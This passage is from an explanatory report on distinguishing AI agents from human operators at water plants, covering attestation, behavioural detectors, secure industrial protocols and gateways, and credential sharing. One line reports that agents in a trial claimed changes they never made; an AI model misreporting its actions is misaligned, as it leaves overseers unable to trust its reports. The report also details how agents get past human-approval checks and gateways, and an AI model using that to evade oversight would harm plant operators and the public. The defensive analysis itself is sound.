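| Agent key | Somebody or something with access to the agent's key signed the command | No registered agent signed the command, but an agent may still have sent it |
| Delegation token | Somebody recorded that the agent could act for Ana | Ana may have acted herself, or an agent may have used her login |
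| Passkey approval | Somebody with Ana's security key, and her PIN or fingerprint, approved this command | Nobody approved the command in this way, but either a person or an agent may have sent it |

In case B, the investigator finds the agent's key and the delegation token, so they can be fairly confident that the dosing agent sent the command. But a person with a stolen key may have sent it instead.

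The records in cases A and C both show only Ana's account. If the plant requires a passkey approval and the agent is working without Ana's knowledge, the command in case C fails. But if Ana knows about the agent, she can touch her security key when the prompt appears, and the two records match again.

A missing signature can still rule out the plant's own agents, provided they can't send a command without signing it. The command could have come from an agent that a member of staff or an intruder brought in, and many of those don't sign. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) tested seven agents that browse the web and names four that don't use Web Bot Auth, the signing scheme for web agents.

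### An agent inside Ana's session

Some agents use a computer much as a person does. They take a screenshot, decide where to click, and send clicks and keystrokes. If such an agent works in the session Ana opened, the SCADA program receives "2.4" and "Enter" from the operating system, exactly as it does when she types them.

The operating system has more information than the SCADA program but usually makes little use of it. *OAMAC* (Mohammed and Orak, 2026) points out that Linux security tools mostly consider who is running a program, not how it was started. An administrator session opened by an intruder over the network therefore looks the same as one opened by someone at the machine.

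Mohammed and Orak's prototype labels each program by its origin, such as physical presence, remote login or background service. A program passes its label on to any program it starts. A plant could use these labels to stop an agent that logged in over the network from changing the dose, but not an agent that Ana started at her own desk, because that agent would inherit the label for physical presence. Mohammed and Orak also acknowledge that programs operated through remote desktop software can appear local.

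Keyboard input doesn't prove that a person was typing either. According to *QUACK! Making the (Rubber) Ducky Talk* (2026), computers implicitly trust keyboards and similar devices, so a keystroke shows only that some device sent it.

Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026), in *I-HITL*, proved a more general limit. If an agent fully controls the computer that carries everything between a person and the service receiving commands, no procedure can accept all of the person's genuine approvals and also reject every false one. The agent can see whatever the computer shows the person and send whatever the person could send, so it can work out what a genuine approval would look like and send that. A password doesn't help, because the person types it into the same computer.

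The proof assumes the worst case, in which an agent controls Ana's whole computer. Many agents control only one window or browser tab, and ordinary security software may keep them there, but the control server can't determine from Ana's messages how much of her computer an agent controls. The server needs evidence from a device that the agent can't control, and a way to check that the device is genuine.

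### How a computer proves what it is running

Remote attestation lets one computer check the software on another. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), an informational document and not a standard, describes the general design. Its example uses include having dangerous equipment, such as a power grid or a chemical plant, accept commands only from devices that meet its owner's policy.

For Ana's console, the check could work like this:

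1. When the console powers on, it runs a small program from read-only memory. This program and a security chip, called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), form the hardware root of trust, which the plant has to trust from the start.
2. The program computes a hash of the next piece of software, the bootloader, and sends it to the TPM before starting the bootloader. The bootloader does the same for the operating system, which can do the same for the SCADA program. Engineers call this measuring the software.
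3. The TPM combines each new hash *m* with the value *R* that it already holds, using a hash function *H*:

   *R*ᵢ₊₁ = *H*(*R*ᵢ ‖ *m*ᵢ₊₁)

The symbol ‖ means that the TPM joins the two values before hashing them. Software can't reset *R* without restarting the console, so a malicious program can't erase its own measurement.
4. A separate computer, the verifier, sends the console a nonce. The TPM signs the nonce and *R* with a key that stays in the chip. *Peacock* (2026) describes this signed report, called a quote. The nonce prevents an old quote from being replayed.
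5. The verifier checks the signature and confirms that the key belongs to a genuine TPM. It then compares *R* with the values on a list of approved software.
6. If *R* is on the list, the verifier tells the control server that the check passed, and the server can then accept commands from the console.

If somebody changes even one byte of the operating system, *R* no longer matches, but the console still starts. *SGXIO* (2017), an early design for secure input and output, distinguishes measuring software from blocking it. A measured start-up records a compromised system but doesn't stop it from running, so the control server has to refuse commands from any console without a good result.

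### A locked-down operator console

Attestation identifies software, not people. The plant could still use it as evidence of a person by building a console on which an agent cannot run. The console would have a built-in keyboard and screen, no spare ports, no web browser and no remote access. Its list of approved software would contain only the operating system and the SCADA program, and the control server would accept manual dose changes only from this console.

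If this console passed the check and then sent 2.4, the most likely explanation would be that a person entered it. This comes closest to positive evidence of human input, and is much stronger evidence than a missing agent signature.

The console should also sign each command with a key in its TPM, so that nobody can send a command from elsewhere in its name. The TPM stops a malicious program on the console from copying the key, but may not stop it from requesting signatures. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a design for hardware-protected agent keys, warns that most desktop operating systems can't attest which program requested a signature. Signing therefore works better on a console with few programs than on an ordinary office computer.

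A smaller device could do a similar job. Breckenridge and colleagues examined which existing devices could prove a person's approval even if an agent controlled the main computer. The security key that Ana uses for her passkey isn't enough, because it has no display. Some hardware wallets, which protect cryptocurrency, have a screen and buttons that an agent can't reach, and could work with a purpose-built app. They also built a phone app that meets their conditions if the phone's operating system is sound.

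They set a stricter condition for cases where a person wants the agent to approve things for her. The device must then prove that she can't copy its key and give it to the agent. A waterworks would need this stricter condition, because in case C Ana may be the one hiding the agent. Even so, the researchers assume that an agent can't physically press the buttons, and they don't try to establish whether the person reads what she approves.

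None of these devices can detect that Ana got the dose from a chatbot on her phone. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) suggests recording when people taking online surveys switch windows, which can reveal that they are getting help from AI. It wouldn't reveal a phone on the desk. The plant could ban phones from the control room, but Ana might have asked the chatbot before her shift. The approved software could also contain AI. If the SCADA program uses AI to suggest doses, the console would show Ana those suggestions and still pass every check.

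Remote access is a more practical problem. A small waterworks may have nobody on site at night and rely on an operator who logs in from home. If the plant adds remote desktop software to the approved list, attestation can confirm that the software is unmodified, but not whether a human or an AI is controlling it from the other end. The operator would need an attested console at home too, which is possible but expensive.

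The measurements can also be incomplete or out of date. *TPMSpy* (2026) presents a tool that records all communication with a simulated TPM while a computer starts. It can find errors in the start-up log but can't guarantee that the computer measured every program it ran. If a program was never measured, the log and the TPM's signed values still agree. Breckenridge and colleagues warn that attestation only shows a device's state at one moment. On the Android version of their app, an attacker who takes over the core of the operating system after start-up can go unnoticed until the next restart. On an iPhone, the period in which a takeover can go unnoticed begins when the user enrols the app and has no fixed end.

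The plant also has to trust the companies that make the chips and vouch for their keys. It would have to revise the approved list with every software update, or the control server would start rejecting commands from the plant's operators. A waterworks with three consoles could probably manage this, but it would be a lot of work for a utility with hundreds of sites.

### Telling agents from people by their behaviour

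A detector needs no special console, so a plant could try it on the computers it already has. Several recent studies report excellent results, but nearly all are about websites.

Wang and colleagues ran each of their seven agents 1,000 times on a test website, where the agents booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum. They compared these runs with 546 sessions by 56 students. The students moved the pointer continuously, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to each target. The students also typed more slowly and less regularly. A classifier trained on typing, scrolling and pointer movement could tell the agents from one another and from the students almost perfectly.

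The classifier did worse on a task that the researchers had left out of its training. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a classifier's identifications that are right with the share of actual cases it finds. A perfect score is 1.

| Test | Behaviour only | Behaviour and browser details |
|---|---|---|
| Same three tasks as in training | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Forum, not in training | 0.800 | 0.932 |
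| Shopping, not in training | 0.743 | 0.971 |
| Flight booking, not in training | 0.630 | 0.968 |

The drop may matter less for a plant than it seems to, since some of the errors could come from confusing one agent with another, which is less serious than confusing an agent with Ana. But browser details, such as fonts and screen size, might not help much at a waterworks, where an agent in Ana's session would use her workstation. Wang and colleagues also didn't design the classifier to identify agents outside its training set.

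Detectors built for older bots can miss AI agents. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, trained four kinds of classifier on sessions by people and simulated bots, then tested them on 1,025 sessions by an AI agent. Three classifiers mistook 30 to 39 per cent of the agent's sessions for human ones, while the fourth identified them all. When they added agent sessions to the training data, the new classifiers identified every agent session in the test.

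That perfect score comes from a narrow test. All the agent sessions came from Claude controlling a Chrome browser, and the human sessions came from people solving puzzles that websites use to block bots. The result held when the researchers removed measurements that might reflect the difference in tasks. But they concluded that the classifiers were detecting how the browser automation tool produces clicks and movements, not how an AI reasons. Many operator screens are desktop programs, which may not produce the same evidence.

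A set-point change also gives a detector very little to examine, because Ana can type "2.4" and press Enter in a few seconds. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports 100 per cent accuracy in separating six agents from people and from conventional web crawlers, using both network traffic and behaviour. After only three requests to the website, though, the F1 score was just over 0.6. Wang and colleagues' behavioural classifier needed about three minutes of activity to perform at its best.

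New agents are probably the hardest problem. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro et al., 2026) tested whether a classifier could identify which of 14 AI models was controlling a browser. The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.96 for the easiest model when all the models used the same software framework. With another framework, it did little better than guessing. Training on both frameworks raised the average score to between 0.74 and 0.81.

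They also left each model out of the training data in turn and tested whether the classifier could recognise it as unfamiliar. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored above 0.6 for most models, but below 0.5 for one model on three of the four sets of tasks. They assumed the visitor was already known to be an agent, so the study doesn't measure how often people would be mistaken for agents. Still, the results give little reason to expect a detector to stay accurate when agents change.

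Searching the workstation for an agent may work better than watching the pointer. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested such a search on a Windows computer with 12 simple agents and 9 harmless workloads. Some of the harmless programs behaved just like agents, connecting to an online service and running commands, but the service had nothing to do with AI. Two detection rules based on behaviour alone flagged all of these look-alikes. The paper's own tool, which also checked which service a program was using and what was installed, flagged none of them and found every agent in most of its five runs.

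Even this tool detected an agent in only about one scan in three when the agent ran occasionally. The test was also small and ran on one computer, and Canale and Soulis say it can't be used to rank detectors. Their approach might suit a control room, where workstations run few programs and an unfamiliar one stands out. But it can't find an agent on Ana's phone, and a clean scan doesn't show that the workstation was clean an hour earlier.

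### How many flags would be right

Even if a detector performs well in a study, most of the sessions it flags as agents can be human at a plant where agents rarely use people's accounts. Studies often test similar numbers of agent and human sessions. Choudhary and colleagues, for example, used equal numbers of people, bots and agents in their main tests.

Suppose a utility records 10,000 commands under human accounts. A detector flags 95 per cent of the commands that agents sent and mistakenly flags 2 per cent of those that people sent. These figures are illustrative.

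| | Agents send 5% | Agents send 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Commands from agents | 500 | 50 |
| Correct flags | 475 | 47.5 |
| False flags | 190 | 199 |
| All flags | 665 | 246.5 |
| Share of flags that are right | 71% | 19% |

The half commands are averages. If *p* is the share of commands that agents send, *s* the share of those that the detector flags, and *f* its false alarm rate, then:

share of flags that are right = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

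The detector is equally good in both columns, but the second has so few agents that false alarms outnumber correct flags by four to one.

Blocking every flagged command would therefore be a bad idea. Even in the first column, the plant would block 190 legitimate changes, some of which might be urgent. The mistakes might also fall mostly on a few people. An operator who types unusually because of an injured hand could have her commands blocked all day.

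Flags are much more useful for starting an inquiry, because a mistake then wastes a few minutes of somebody's time instead of leaving the wrong dose in the water. An investigator can also look for other evidence, such as an unfamiliar program on the workstation. Suppose a second check has the same error rates as the detector but makes unrelated mistakes. In the second column, it would confirm about 45 of the correct flags and 4 of the false ones, so about 92 per cent of the confirmed flags would be right. Real checks probably share some mistakes with the detector, so the improvement would be smaller.

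For an urgent command, the plant could ask Ana to confirm the flagged dose on a separate trusted display. This would delay her only briefly and would protect against an agent acting without her knowledge, but not against one she was using deliberately.

The same figures give the chance that an unflagged command came from an agent. In the first column, the detector leaves 9,335 commands unflagged, and 25 of them come from agents, so the chance is about 0.3 per cent, down from 5 per cent before the check. But if the agents are new and the detector catches only half of their commands, 250 of 9,560 unflagged commands come from agents, or 2.6 per cent. Operators who don't know how well their detector works on new agents can't tell which of these percentages is closer to the truth.

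### Blind trials on operator consoles

None of these studies tested trained operators at a plant's control screens. A blind trial could do so on a simulator, with operators and several kinds of agent making the same set-point changes from identical consoles. Investigators would use the records a plant normally keeps to decide who or what sent each command. Some of the agents should be absent from the detector's training data.

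The trial would need many human commands to measure the false alarm rate. If a detector raises no false alarms in *n* independent human commands, the true rate is below 3/*n* with about 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent would therefore take about 3,000 commands with no false alarms. The commands should come from many operators, because a hundred from one operator mostly show how that person types. With a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, about 83 per cent of the flags in the second column would be right, instead of 19 per cent.

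The organisers should also repeat the trial on locked-down consoles and ask some operators to get the doses they enter from a chatbot on a phone. If investigators could reliably detect agents in Ana's session but not advice from her phone, a plant could reasonably enforce a rule that only people may enter certain commands, but not a rule that only people may decide what to enter.

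## Can industrial equipment carry and check these proofs?

Most existing equipment can't carry or check these proofs. A plain Modbus message has no room for an agent's signature, a delegation token or Ana's approval, so the PLC has to rely on the control server to check all three. Secure versions of industrial protocols let a controller check which device or account is sending a command, but they were not designed to distinguish people from AI agents. Engineers have therefore proposed an enforcement gateway, a checkpoint on the path to the equipment that verifies a command's proofs and blocks the command if they fail.

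### What the secure protocols check

Modbus Organization's *MODBUS/TCP Security* (2021) specifies a version of Modbus that sends the usual twelve-byte request, unchanged, through a mutual TLS connection. The control server's certificate can name one role, such as "Operator". For every request, a PLC that supports roles checks whether that role may use that function on that register, and returns an error if it may not. The manufacturer designs the format of these rules, and the plant writes the rules.

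The PLC can now verify that the control server sent the command, but it still can't tell cases A, B and C apart. A plant could give the server another certificate, with the role "AI agent", and use it only for the dosing agent's commands. The PLC could then let that role change only the chlorine set point. This would work in case B, but in case C the server would attribute the agent's command to Ana and send it under the operator role.

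Other protocols have similar limits:

| Protocol | What the receiver can authenticate | Can it tell Ana from an agent? | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modbus Security | The device at the other end, and its role | Only if they use separate certificates | Limited |
| DNP3 Secure Authentication | A sender that shares a secret key with it | Only if they use separate keys | Rare |
| OPC UA | The client program and the user who logged in | Only if the agent has its own login | Widely available, but plants often turn signing off |
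| IEC 62351, which secures power-grid protocols such as IEC 61850 | The devices at both ends, and a role | Only if they use separate certificates | Reliable figures are hard to find |

IEC 61850 comes closest to labelling a command's source. Its control commands include an originator category, which separates an operator's command from one sent by an automatic function. *A Setpoint Write Is Not Actuation* (Das, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, proposes including this label in the hash that the equipment checks. But the sender fills in the label, so a command from an agent working through an operator's screen would still be labelled as the operator's.

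In DNP3 Secure Authentication, a device that receives an important command replies with a random challenge, and the sender answers with a keyed hash. Sharif's rival draft, *ATTP for Industrial Control Systems* (2026), points out that this doesn't provide non-repudiation, because both ends hold the same key.

Sharif also writes that plants rarely use DNP3's authentication and frequently disable OPC UA's signing for performance. He is promoting an alternative, but official guidance describes similar problems. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with four other US departments and agencies, says that most OT networks run without authentication or encryption, and that plants often disable secure features to simplify integration or keep older equipment working. ("Zero trust" is the principle of checking every access instead of trusting whatever is already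 on the network.)

The cryptography is mostly good enough. Clark and Chothia, in *A Comparison of Security ICS Communication Protocols*, found that the best TLS-based designs offer very strong security. Of the designs that don't use TLS, SSP-21 had the strongest security properties, but none of the devices they looked at supported it. They also identified a major problem with TLS in plants that use intrusion detection systems, which need to read the traffic that TLS normally encrypts. Modbus Security avoids this problem with an option that authenticates messages without encrypting them.

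Many older PLCs can't use any of this because they communicate over serial cables. *Modbus Serial Link Communication Security Protocol Reference Specification and implementation guide* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes protection for serial Modbus, which still has no standard security.

### An envelope for agents' commands

Morrison's draft is the most complete attempt to supply what these protocols leave out. In August 2026, Morrison published a revision with a second author, Whiteside. It attaches a signed envelope to each command from an agent:

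| Part of the envelope | In the chlorine example |
|---|---|
| Agent identity | The dosing agent's identifier and signature |
| Principal | A reference to Ana that the gateway can look up |
| Authorisation grant | Ana's signed permission for this agent to write the chlorine set point until 18:00 |
| Human approval | A named person's signature on this exact change, if the risk requires it |
| Audit record | A signed entry in an append-only log, linking the agent, Ana, the grant, any approval, the set point and the time |

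The July version called the grant "consent". The August version acknowledges that one of its source drafts, on disclosing personal data, lets somebody read information but not command equipment. The revised grant therefore has to name the equipment, the type of command and the agent. The principal signs it and can withdraw it, and it expires. It doesn't have to include a range of values, so the plant has to set the 1.5 to 2.5 mg/L limit elsewhere.

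Morrison does this through three risk classes:

- **Observe** covers reading data. If the plant applies the scheme to reading at all, the envelope needs only the agent's identity and an audit record.
- **Adjust** covers changes within a safe range that the plant has approved beforehand. The envelope needs everything except the human approval, which is recommended but optional.
- **State-change** covers commands with consequences for safety or reliability, such as operating a breaker or leaving the safe range. The envelope needs all five parts, without exception.

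Suppose the dosing agent requests 2.4 mg/L. The plant has classed doses from 1.5 to 2.5 mg/L as Adjust, so the gateway checks the agent's signature, Ana's grant and the audit record, then sends the value 240 to the PLC. A request for 2.8 mg/L is a State-change, which the gateway refuses unless a named person has signed that exact dose.

A dose of 24 mg/L is also a State-change, so the gateway would let it through if Ana approved it by mistake. Only a limit in the PLC would then stop it.

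The gateway keeps a record of used approvals so that no one can reuse them. This record has to survive a restart or a power cut, and it works only if one gateway handles every agent command for that piece of equipment. Sharif wants a spare gateway to take over within 100 milliseconds of a failure. To prevent reuse after a takeover, a plant would have to keep the spare's record up to date.

Sometimes the gateway can't determine whether a command it sent took effect, for example because the PLC's reply never arrives. Morrison requires the gateway to record the outcome as unresolved and treat a retry as a new command, with a new human approval if the class requires one. The gateway must not ask the agent what happened, which seems wise because agents in Joo and Kim's trial reported changes they had never made. It is less clear how the outcome gets into the audit record, which has to accompany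 the command before anyone knows the outcome.

The larger gap is that only agents' commands need an envelope, so the agent in case C can leave it out. To close it, the plant would have to require proof from people too, or make them use the locked-down console.

No plant could buy this scheme today. The draft depends on five other unfinished drafts. It doesn't specify a format for the whole envelope or a way for Modbus or any other protocol to carry it. Working programs exist for some of the parts, but the August revision reports no interoperable implementations of the envelope.

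### Keeping identity checks away from safety functions

Morrison's one absolute rule is that no safety function may depend on the envelope. The chlorine analyser must be able to stop the dosing pump even if every network is down and every certificate has expired. Emergency shutdown systems and relays that protect power lines must also work in those conditions.

This is Morrison's main disagreement with Sharif, who gives agents trust levels from 0 to 4 and requires higher levels for more dangerous commands. In Sharif's guidance for oil and gas, an emergency shutdown command must come from a level 4 agent and be checked by two gateways. If a fire damaged the gateways, a legitimate shutdown command might not get through. Morrison is right to object, because a missed shutdown is usually much worse than an unnecessary one.

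Sharif's approach makes more sense for commands that weaken a protection. In one of his examples, a gateway stops a compromised agent from opening a safety relief valve. A plant should similarly check who wants to raise the analyser's limit from 3.0 to 30 mg/L, since an attacker might do that before raising the dose. Morrison's rule protects the safety function's ability to act, so it seems to allow this check on who can change the function's settings.

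An agent's own emergency stop is harder to classify. Morrison lists emergency stops among the commands the envelope is meant for, and stopping the dosing pump would probably count as a State-change. If so, a dosing agent that noticed an overdose would have to wait for a person's approval, while the analyser could stop the pump at once. A plant therefore shouldn't rely on its agent for emergency protection.

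### Milliseconds and minutes

When a relay detects a short circuit on a power line, it has to open a breaker almost immediately. IEC 61850 allows certain protection messages a maximum of 3 milliseconds from end to end, according to Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*, an account of a CISA report from February 2026. Operators told CISA they worried that signing would take too long on devices with little processing power.

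Sharif gives an example in which a gateway check takes 1.87 milliseconds, including 0.8 for checking the signature on the agent's credential and 0.8 for the signature on the command. These figures are illustrative, not measurements from a plant. The closest he comes to a measurement is reporting that a three-dollar microcontroller has produced a signature in under 10 milliseconds, which is already too slow for the relay. Das expects a check on the plant's existing command server to take well under 1 to 5 milliseconds, but gives no measurements either.

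Sharif limits a gateway's total delay to 5 milliseconds. The table compares that limit with the time available for different jobs:

| Job | Time available | Share that a 5 ms check would use |
|---|---|---|
| Protection message in a substation | 3 ms | 167% |
| A fast control loop | 20 ms | 25% |
| A control server that polls its devices every 5 seconds | 5,000 ms | 0.1% |
| A new setting from K-water's models at their fastest | 60,000 ms | 0.008% |

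A signature check is therefore impractical for the relay but hardly noticeable for the chlorine dose. Das would leave fast control loops inside the PLC and check only the set points that people and agents send it.

The same breaker can receive both kinds of command. A relay's trip command must take effect immediately and needs no envelope. An operator's or agent's command to open the breaker for maintenance can wait a minute for somebody to approve it.

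A keyed hash is much faster to compute than a signature, so it may suit protection messages better. But as with DNP3, it can't prove to an outsider which end created the message. That matters less for a relay, because investigators already know that an automatic device sent the trip message.

A large site may also send more messages than a gateway can check one at a time. Sharif wants each gateway to handle 10,000 messages a second. If each check takes 1.87 milliseconds, a gateway checking one message at a time could handle about 535 a second, so it would need to run about 19 checks in parallel. A waterworks that changes a few settings a minute wouldn't have this problem.

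### Keys in equipment that lasts for decades

For set points, managing the keys is a bigger problem than checking signatures quickly. CISA says OT equipment has a lifecycle of decades, and older parts may no longer receive security support. Sharif's minimum for a device that checks signatures itself is a 32-bit, 160 MHz processor with 256 KB of memory. A plant with weaker PLCs would have to replace them or put a gateway in front of them.

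Operators told CISA that upgrading a component for secure communication could cost as much as the original, sometimes with licence fees on top. According to Help Net Security, most of those interviewed also found certificates difficult to set up and maintain. Field staff look after the devices and security staff the certificates, and often neither group is fully responsible for renewing the certificates on the devices.

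The sample certificate in the Modbus Security specification is valid for one year. A plant with 40 PLCs that each last 20 years would have to renew such certificates about 800 times. The signature method will probably change in that time too. Sharif notes that the method he requires would not withstand a quantum computer.

Operators fear that an expired certificate could make a device drop a critical safety message. CISA recommends signing over encryption partly because signed messages remain readable after a certificate expires, so operations can continue, but only if the receiver still accepts those messages. Morrison's gateway would refuse any agent command whose proof had expired.

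It can make sense to use both approaches in one plant. If the dosing agent's certificate expires, the PLC keeps the old dose and Ana has time to fix the problem. It is safer for protection devices to raise an alarm and keep accepting each other's messages.

Many plants also cut themselves off from outside networks, by design or during an incident. *An Automated, Disruption-Tolerant Device Authentication…* (2019) argues that electric utilities can't count on reaching an online service for every authentication, and that keeping revocation lists up to date on scattered equipment is too burdensome. Morrison therefore requires the gateway to work offline with stored copies of the agents' keys, the list of approvers and the state of the audit log. The plant declares a maximum age for each copy, and the gateway refuses the agent's commands once a copy exceeds it.

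Working offline requires creating proofs as well as checking them. Each command needs a new entry in the audit log and evidence that the log has accepted it. If an outside company ran the log, the dosing agent couldn't complete an envelope while the plant was cut off, even though the gateway could still check one. The plant would therefore need a log on its own network.

### Where to check the command

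A plant can check commands in the PLC, at a gateway in front of it or in the supervisory system:

| Place of the check | Commands that can go round it | What the PLC still can't see |
|---|---|---|
| PLC | Changes made by hand at the pump, or by a new program that somebody loads into the PLC | The agent, Ana and any approval, unless the envelope reaches the PLC |
| Enforcement gateway | Commands from any device that can reach the PLC without passing the gateway | The proofs that the gateway checked, because it passes on an ordinary Modbus message |
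| Supervisory system | Commands that a program or intruder sends straight to the PLC | Who or what gave the supervisory system the command |

A check in the PLC is the hardest to bypass, but it usually requires new equipment. The supervisory system is the easiest place to start because it already has the agent's key, the delegation token and Ana's session, but a check there can't protect a PLC that accepts commands from other machines.

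For most existing plants, a gateway directly in front of the PLC is probably the best compromise. Das argues that the check belongs in the last software component that can still refuse a command, and that a component doesn't qualify if others can bypass it. If the PLC still accepts plain Modbus from any computer on the network, the agent or an intruder can bypass the gateway's check, so the plant would have to make the PLC accept connections only from the gateway.

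Sharif recommends placing gateways between the business networks and the control network, which would stop an unauthorised agent on an office computer. He also claims that this would have prevented the 2021 incident at a waterworks in Oldsmar, Florida, where somebody reportedly used remote access to an operator's screen to raise the sodium hydroxide dose. That is doubtful, because his layout puts the operator screens on the same side of the gateway as the PLCs, so a command from such a screen would never cross it. A gateway closer to the PLC would receive the command, but if the screen signed commands automatically, the intruder's command would carry a valid signature.

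A gateway also has to translate the agent's signed request, such as "write 780 to register 40001", into a Modbus message that the PLC can read. In Sharif's example, the gateway writes to address 40001, but many equipment manuals use "40001" for the register at address 0. If an agent followed such a manual, the gateway would write to a different register from the one the manual describes, even though every signature was valid. The plant therefore has to protect and test the gateway's translation table as carefully as its keys.

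Das would reduce such errors by hashing the device, the name of the set point, the value, the units and the operating mode together. The gateway would compare this hash with the live command immediately before sending it. Permission to set 8.0 bar would then not allow a command to set 18.0 bar or to adjust a neighbouring valve. The late check also helps if a technician switches the pump to local control while a command is queued.

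Plants can introduce all this in stages. Das suggests starting with one interface that a new AI assistant uses, and measuring the delay and how many commands the gateway refuses. Sharif would first record unsigned commands, then warn about them, and finally block them, with at least 30 days for each phase. A trial like that could reveal a forgotten program that the plant depends on before the gateway starts blocking it.

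### When refusals help an attacker

A gateway that refuses whatever it can't verify gives attackers a new target, because they can block genuine commands without forging a signature. They could cut the gateway off from its key updates, flood it with false signatures, or change its clock. Sharif's gateway rejects commands whose timestamps differ from its own clock by more than 30 seconds. Sharif also wants the gateway to block all traffic if it crashes.

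Morrison acknowledges this danger and relies mainly on the stored keys and revocation lists, which let the gateway keep working without a connection until they reach their maximum age. Suppose the gateway receives its last update at noon, and the plant withdraws a stolen agent key at 12:01. With a maximum age of 24 hours, a gateway that an attacker has cut off would accept the stolen key until noon the next day. With a maximum age of one hour, it would reject the stolen key from 13:00, but it would also reject every legitimate agent's key. Sharif's target of withdrawing a key everywhere within one second doesn't help while the gateway is unreachable.

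The process also keeps running when the gateway refuses a command. The PLC keeps dosing at 1.8 mg/L, and the safety functions still work. If the chlorine at the far end of the network would take six hours to fall too low, an operator who lives an hour away has time to drive in and change the dose by hand. If a process could become dangerous within ten minutes, the plant needs somebody on site or an automatic protection that acts sooner. Engineers should work out how long each process can safely run without a new command before they let a gateway refuse commands.

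CISA calls emergency access "non-negotiable" and recommends planning and documenting it in advance. Sharif offers two versions. In the first, someone at the gateway uses a hardware token or a biometric check to get a top-level credential for up to 60 minutes, and the gateway records everything they do with it. This keeps the checks running but needs a working gateway. In the second, someone turns a physical key that lets commands bypass the gateway. An attacker already on the network could make the gateway refuse commands until the staff turned the key, then send unsigned commands of their own.

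Switching the pump to local control is safer for the chlorine dose. The operator can set the dose at the pump, and the PLC can ignore the network until the operator switches the pump back.

Another advantage of Morrison's draft in such an attack is that it requires envelopes only from agents, so Ana could still change the dose from her screen if the gateway refused every agent. But an agent with her login could do the same. If the plant prevented this by demanding proofs from people too, an attacker who disabled the checks could also lock out Ana. Das would exempt ordinary operator screens during a trial but eventually hold them to the same rules as agents.

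A locked-down console with its own connection to the PLC would let Ana send commands without relying on the gateway, and an agent would find it hard to use. A utility with unstaffed pumping stations would need a console at each station and somebody close enough to reach it in time.

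## Who answers when people and agents share credentials?

If an AI agent changes the chlorine dose through Ana's login and customers fall ill, investigators will find only Ana's name in the log. She may have to answer for a dose she didn't choose. A shared login also lets an operator who mistypes a dose blame an agent.

The organisation that runs the plant will usually have to answer to its customers in either case. How much blame Ana deserves is harder to decide and depends on evidence that a shared login doesn't provide.

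### How many organisations share credentials

The most quoted figure comes from the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a not-for-profit that promotes good security practice. Its *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports that 68 per cent of organisations cannot clearly distinguish AI agents' actions from people's.

Asked how clearly they could tell AI agents from humans, 32 per cent of survey respondents said "very clearly". The other 68 per cent may include people who can usually tell. The survey's press release, Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), leaves "very" out of its headline, which makes the figure sound stronger than it is.

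The answers about credentials are more useful here:

| Identity that agents use when they act | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| An application or workload identity | 52% |
| A shared or generic service account | 43% |
| The agent's own dedicated identity | 36% |
| A human user's identity | 31% |
| Unsure | 12% |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because many organisations use several methods. An organisation in the 31 per cent might have one agent or hundreds working through employees' logins.

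CSA surveyed 228 IT and security professionals online in January 2026. Aembit, which sells identity management for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, while CSA's analysts interpreted the answers. The 31 per cent would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points in a random sample of that size, but this sample wasn't random, and people who answer questions about agent identity may have thought about it more than most. The survey is decent evidence that credential sharing is common in offices, but it doesn't measure how common it is at waterworks or what proportion of commands agents send through people's accounts.

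It also measures what professionals believe about their systems. IT Brief UK's *Unknown AI agents plague 82% of enterprises, survey finds* (2026) describes another CSA survey, of 418 professionals, for the company Token Security. 68 per cent claimed strong visibility into their AI agents, but 82 per cent had found agents they didn't know about, so at least half must have given both answers. Some of them may have good visibility now because they looked for unknown agents, but others were probably overconfident.

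The identity company Strata Identity commissioned a third survey, in which the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) found that 84 per cent of respondents doubted they could pass an audit of agent behaviour or access controls. All three sponsors have an interest in making the problem look large.

### Reconstructing case C

Suppose an investigator starts with one line in the supervisory system's log. At 10:03:45, Ana's account changed the chlorine dose from 1.8 to 2.4 mg/L from workstation 3. At least five different events could have produced that line:

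| What happened | What Ana can truthfully deny | What she can't deny |
|---|---|---|
| Ana typed the dose | Nothing | The change |
| She lent her login to an agent so that it could manage the dose | Choosing 2.4, or knowing about this change | Letting the agent change doses |
| She lent her login to an agent so that it could summarise alarms, and it changed the dose | Wanting any change | Giving the agent access that allowed one |
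| A colleague started an agent in a session she had left open | Using an agent at all | Leaving the session open |
| An intruder's agent used her stolen password | Any part in the change | Perhaps nothing |

The investigator needs other records to tell these apart. The workstation may have recorded when somebody last unlocked the screen, which programs were running and whether anyone was connected remotely. If the door reader shows that Ana left the control room at 10:01, she almost certainly didn't type the dose at that workstation.

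Network records can reveal an agent that uses an outside AI service. The plant's firewall might show that workstation 3 sent 400 kilobytes, about the size of a screenshot, to an AI provider at 10:03:39 and received a short reply four seconds later. Encryption hides the contents, but a similar exchange before every dose change would be strong evidence of an agent. A model running on the workstation itself would not produce this traffic.

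The times are useful only if the clocks are synchronized. If the supervisory system's clock were ten seconds slow, the system would record the command at 10:03:35, before the exchange that produced it.

The AI provider's logs could be the best evidence, because they may contain Ana's instructions, the agent's screenshots and the click that set the dose. They could show whether she asked the agent to manage chlorine or only to summarise alarms. But the investigator has to identify the provider and request the logs before it deletes them. If Ana used a personal subscription, the provider may refuse to release anything without her consent or a court order. If she shares that subscription with Ben, the account name could again refer to either of them.

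### What a separate account changes

If the agent had its own account, the log would show the 10:03:45 command under that account, and Ana would no longer have to prove that she didn't send it. The investigator would also know which agent's instructions and provider records to examine. A delegation token could show who had allowed the agent to act.
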